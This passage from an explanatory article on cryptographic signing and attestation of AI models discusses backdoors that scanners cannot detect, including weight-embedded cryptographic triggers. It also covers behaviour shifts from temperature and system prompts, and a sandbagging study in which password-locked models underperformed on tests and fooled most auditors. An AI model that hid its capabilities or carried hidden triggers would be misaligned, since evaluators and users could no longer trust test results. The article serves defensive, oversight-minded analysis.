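| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

With the hard rule, the model memorised many of its examples but learned nothing it could apply to new ones. The proof gives defenders limited help because it assumes they already have representative examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. Getting those examples is the problem the scanners are meant to solve. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a rule and does not cover detecting whether a backdoor exists.

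The limit also applies only to attackers who work through labels. A developer who signs its own model can do more, since it can set the weights directly or choose the random numbers. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into a language model's weights, so that nobody without the key can trigger the hidden behaviour. Theoretical limits therefore give users less protection against a dishonest developer than against an outsider who poisons web pages.

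Signed training records would not solve this problem. Larkfield could sign a truthful statement that it ran a particular program on particular data, and the model could still contain the second kind of backdoor if Larkfield had rigged the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the client would have to supply those numbers or get proof that the trainer drew them fairly. They also suggest making backdoors harmless without finding them, for instance by averaging a model's answers over slightly altered inputs. Averaging works only if the alterations are larger than the attacker's change to the input, and larger alterations make the model less accurate.

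### The same weights, different behaviour

Even a model with no backdoor can behave differently under different settings, so a signature on its files can't guarantee one fixed behaviour. The weights give a probability for each possible next token, and the software that runs the model picks one. Suppose that at one point in a reply Larkfield's model gives a harmless word a probability of 90% and an offensive one 10%. A common setting called temperature controls how the software uses these probabilities, and changing it doesn't alter the signed files. At temperature 0 the software always picks the likelier word. At 1 it picks the offensive word in 10% of replies. At 2 it uses the square roots of the probabilities, which turns odds of nine to one into three to one, so the offensive word appears in 25% of replies.

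A model's behaviour can also depend on its instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues tested their models with a system prompt, a standing instruction that identified each model as "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research". They report that models that had learned a trait from documents about PRISM-4 showed it when prompted to act as PRISM-4. An auditor who tested the same weights without that prompt might see different behaviour. A chat template can also add instructions, as the templates in the malicious GGUF files did.

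The effects of a model's mistake depend on the tools it has. If a model misreads a photograph, its caption will be wrong, and if it can also delete duplicates, the user may lose the picture. The serving software can filter replies, cut off long prompts or send some requests to a different model. Storing the weights at lower precision can also change how a model behaves.

A publisher can sign some of these parts, such as the chat template and default settings. The OMS signature covers them if they are in the model's folder, but whoever runs the model can still override them.

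### What a correct signature makes possible

Testing a model is of little use to people who receive a different one. Without signatures or hashes, Larkfield could send a carefully made version of its model to a testing laboratory and ship a cheaper one, or ship the wrong version by mistake. If the laboratory publishes the hash of the model it tested, a user can compare it with the hash of her own copy. For a model behind a website, the operator or an outside auditor with access to the servers has to make the comparison.

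A hash also makes recall possible. If somebody finds a backdoor in version 2 of the caption model, Larkfield can publish that version's hash, and companies can search their storage for matching files, whatever their names. KIberblick recognised a malicious model on Ollama this way. The search would miss copies that somebody has converted or trained further.

The signature also identifies who is accountable for the model. Unless Larkfield's signing key was stolen, it can't plausibly claim that a download site added the backdoor. Larkfield may not have known about the backdoor, since someone else could have poisoned the training data. But Larkfield is still the one to ask for the training records, and its next release deserves more scrutiny.

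### A signed test result

Suppose Penhallow Testing, an invented laboratory, runs Larkfield's model on 2,000 photographs and judges 1,940 of the captions acceptable. It signs this attestation:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | SHA-256 hash of the signed list of files, beginning 7c1e04 |
| Test | CaptionCheck version 3, with the hash of its photographs and marking rules |
| Settings | Temperature 0, the hash of the system prompt, no tools, and the version of the serving software |
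| Result | 1,940 of 2,000 acceptable (97.0%) |
| Date and signer | 4 November 2026, Penhallow Testing |

A user who knows Penhallow's signing identity can verify that Penhallow made this claim and that nobody has changed it since. She can also check that the hash matches the model she downloaded. If Larkfield retrains the model, the hash changes and the old score does not apply to the new files. The signature does not prove that Penhallow ran the test, or ran it competently, so she has to trust the laboratory on both points.

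The test also limits what the score can show. With 2,000 photographs, the margin of error from chance alone is about 0.7 percentage points either way. If the photographs are mostly of European holidays, the score gives little evidence of how the model would do on weddings in Lagos. It is also weak evidence against a backdoor. If one photograph in 100,000 happened to contain the trigger, a random sample of 2,000 would have about a 2% chance of including one. An attacker could make that chance practically zero by choosing an artificial pattern as the trigger.

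A model can also behave differently when it is being tested. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide what they can do. This matters in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring. One team prepared five models, some trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and another team had to identify those models. After up to 160 hours of work, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three models that were not underperforming. When the rules also allowed it to train the models, it classified two correctly. If the laboratory had signed the low scores, every signature would have been valid and the scores would have been recorded accurately, even though the tests were misleading.

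Five models and one team are too few to estimate how often auditors fail. The study also found that training a model on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every model that was holding back. But it sometimes improved other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

This remedy complicates the attestation, because even brief training changes the weights and therefore the hash. Penhallow would have to record that it tested a derived copy, name both hashes and describe the extra training. A user could then see that the higher score came from the derived copy rather than the exact files she downloaded, but still shows what the released model can be brought to do.

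### Proposals for signing more than the files

OMS version 2 is meant to hold test results of this kind. On the OpenSSF podcast in July 2026, Maruseac said its release had to wait for the new file format, which the group was still discussing.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain of signed statements, from the training data through the weights and any lower-precision version to the running service. Each statement includes the hash of the one before. The service would also sign every reply, together with the hashes of the prompt and the model's weights, so users of a website would have a signed claim about which model answered them. A dishonest operator could still sign a false claim, which Sharif tries to limit with evidence from the hardware that runs the model.

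The proposal expressly leaves out checks on behaviour. It has no separate fields for the system prompt, sampling settings or tools, so two services with the same signed weights could behave differently and the signature would not show the difference. The statement about training data can record that the developer screened for poisoned documents and flagged none. In Sharif's example of a training set with 15 million documents, 250 poisoned ones would make up 0.0017% of the total. Signing the screening result does not make the screening more likely to find them.

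Sharif's proposal is not an adopted standard but an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The version of 31 March expired on 2 October 2026. The proposal uses an elliptic-curve signature scheme, which Sharif acknowledges a quantum computer could break, and leaves post-quantum signatures to a later revision.
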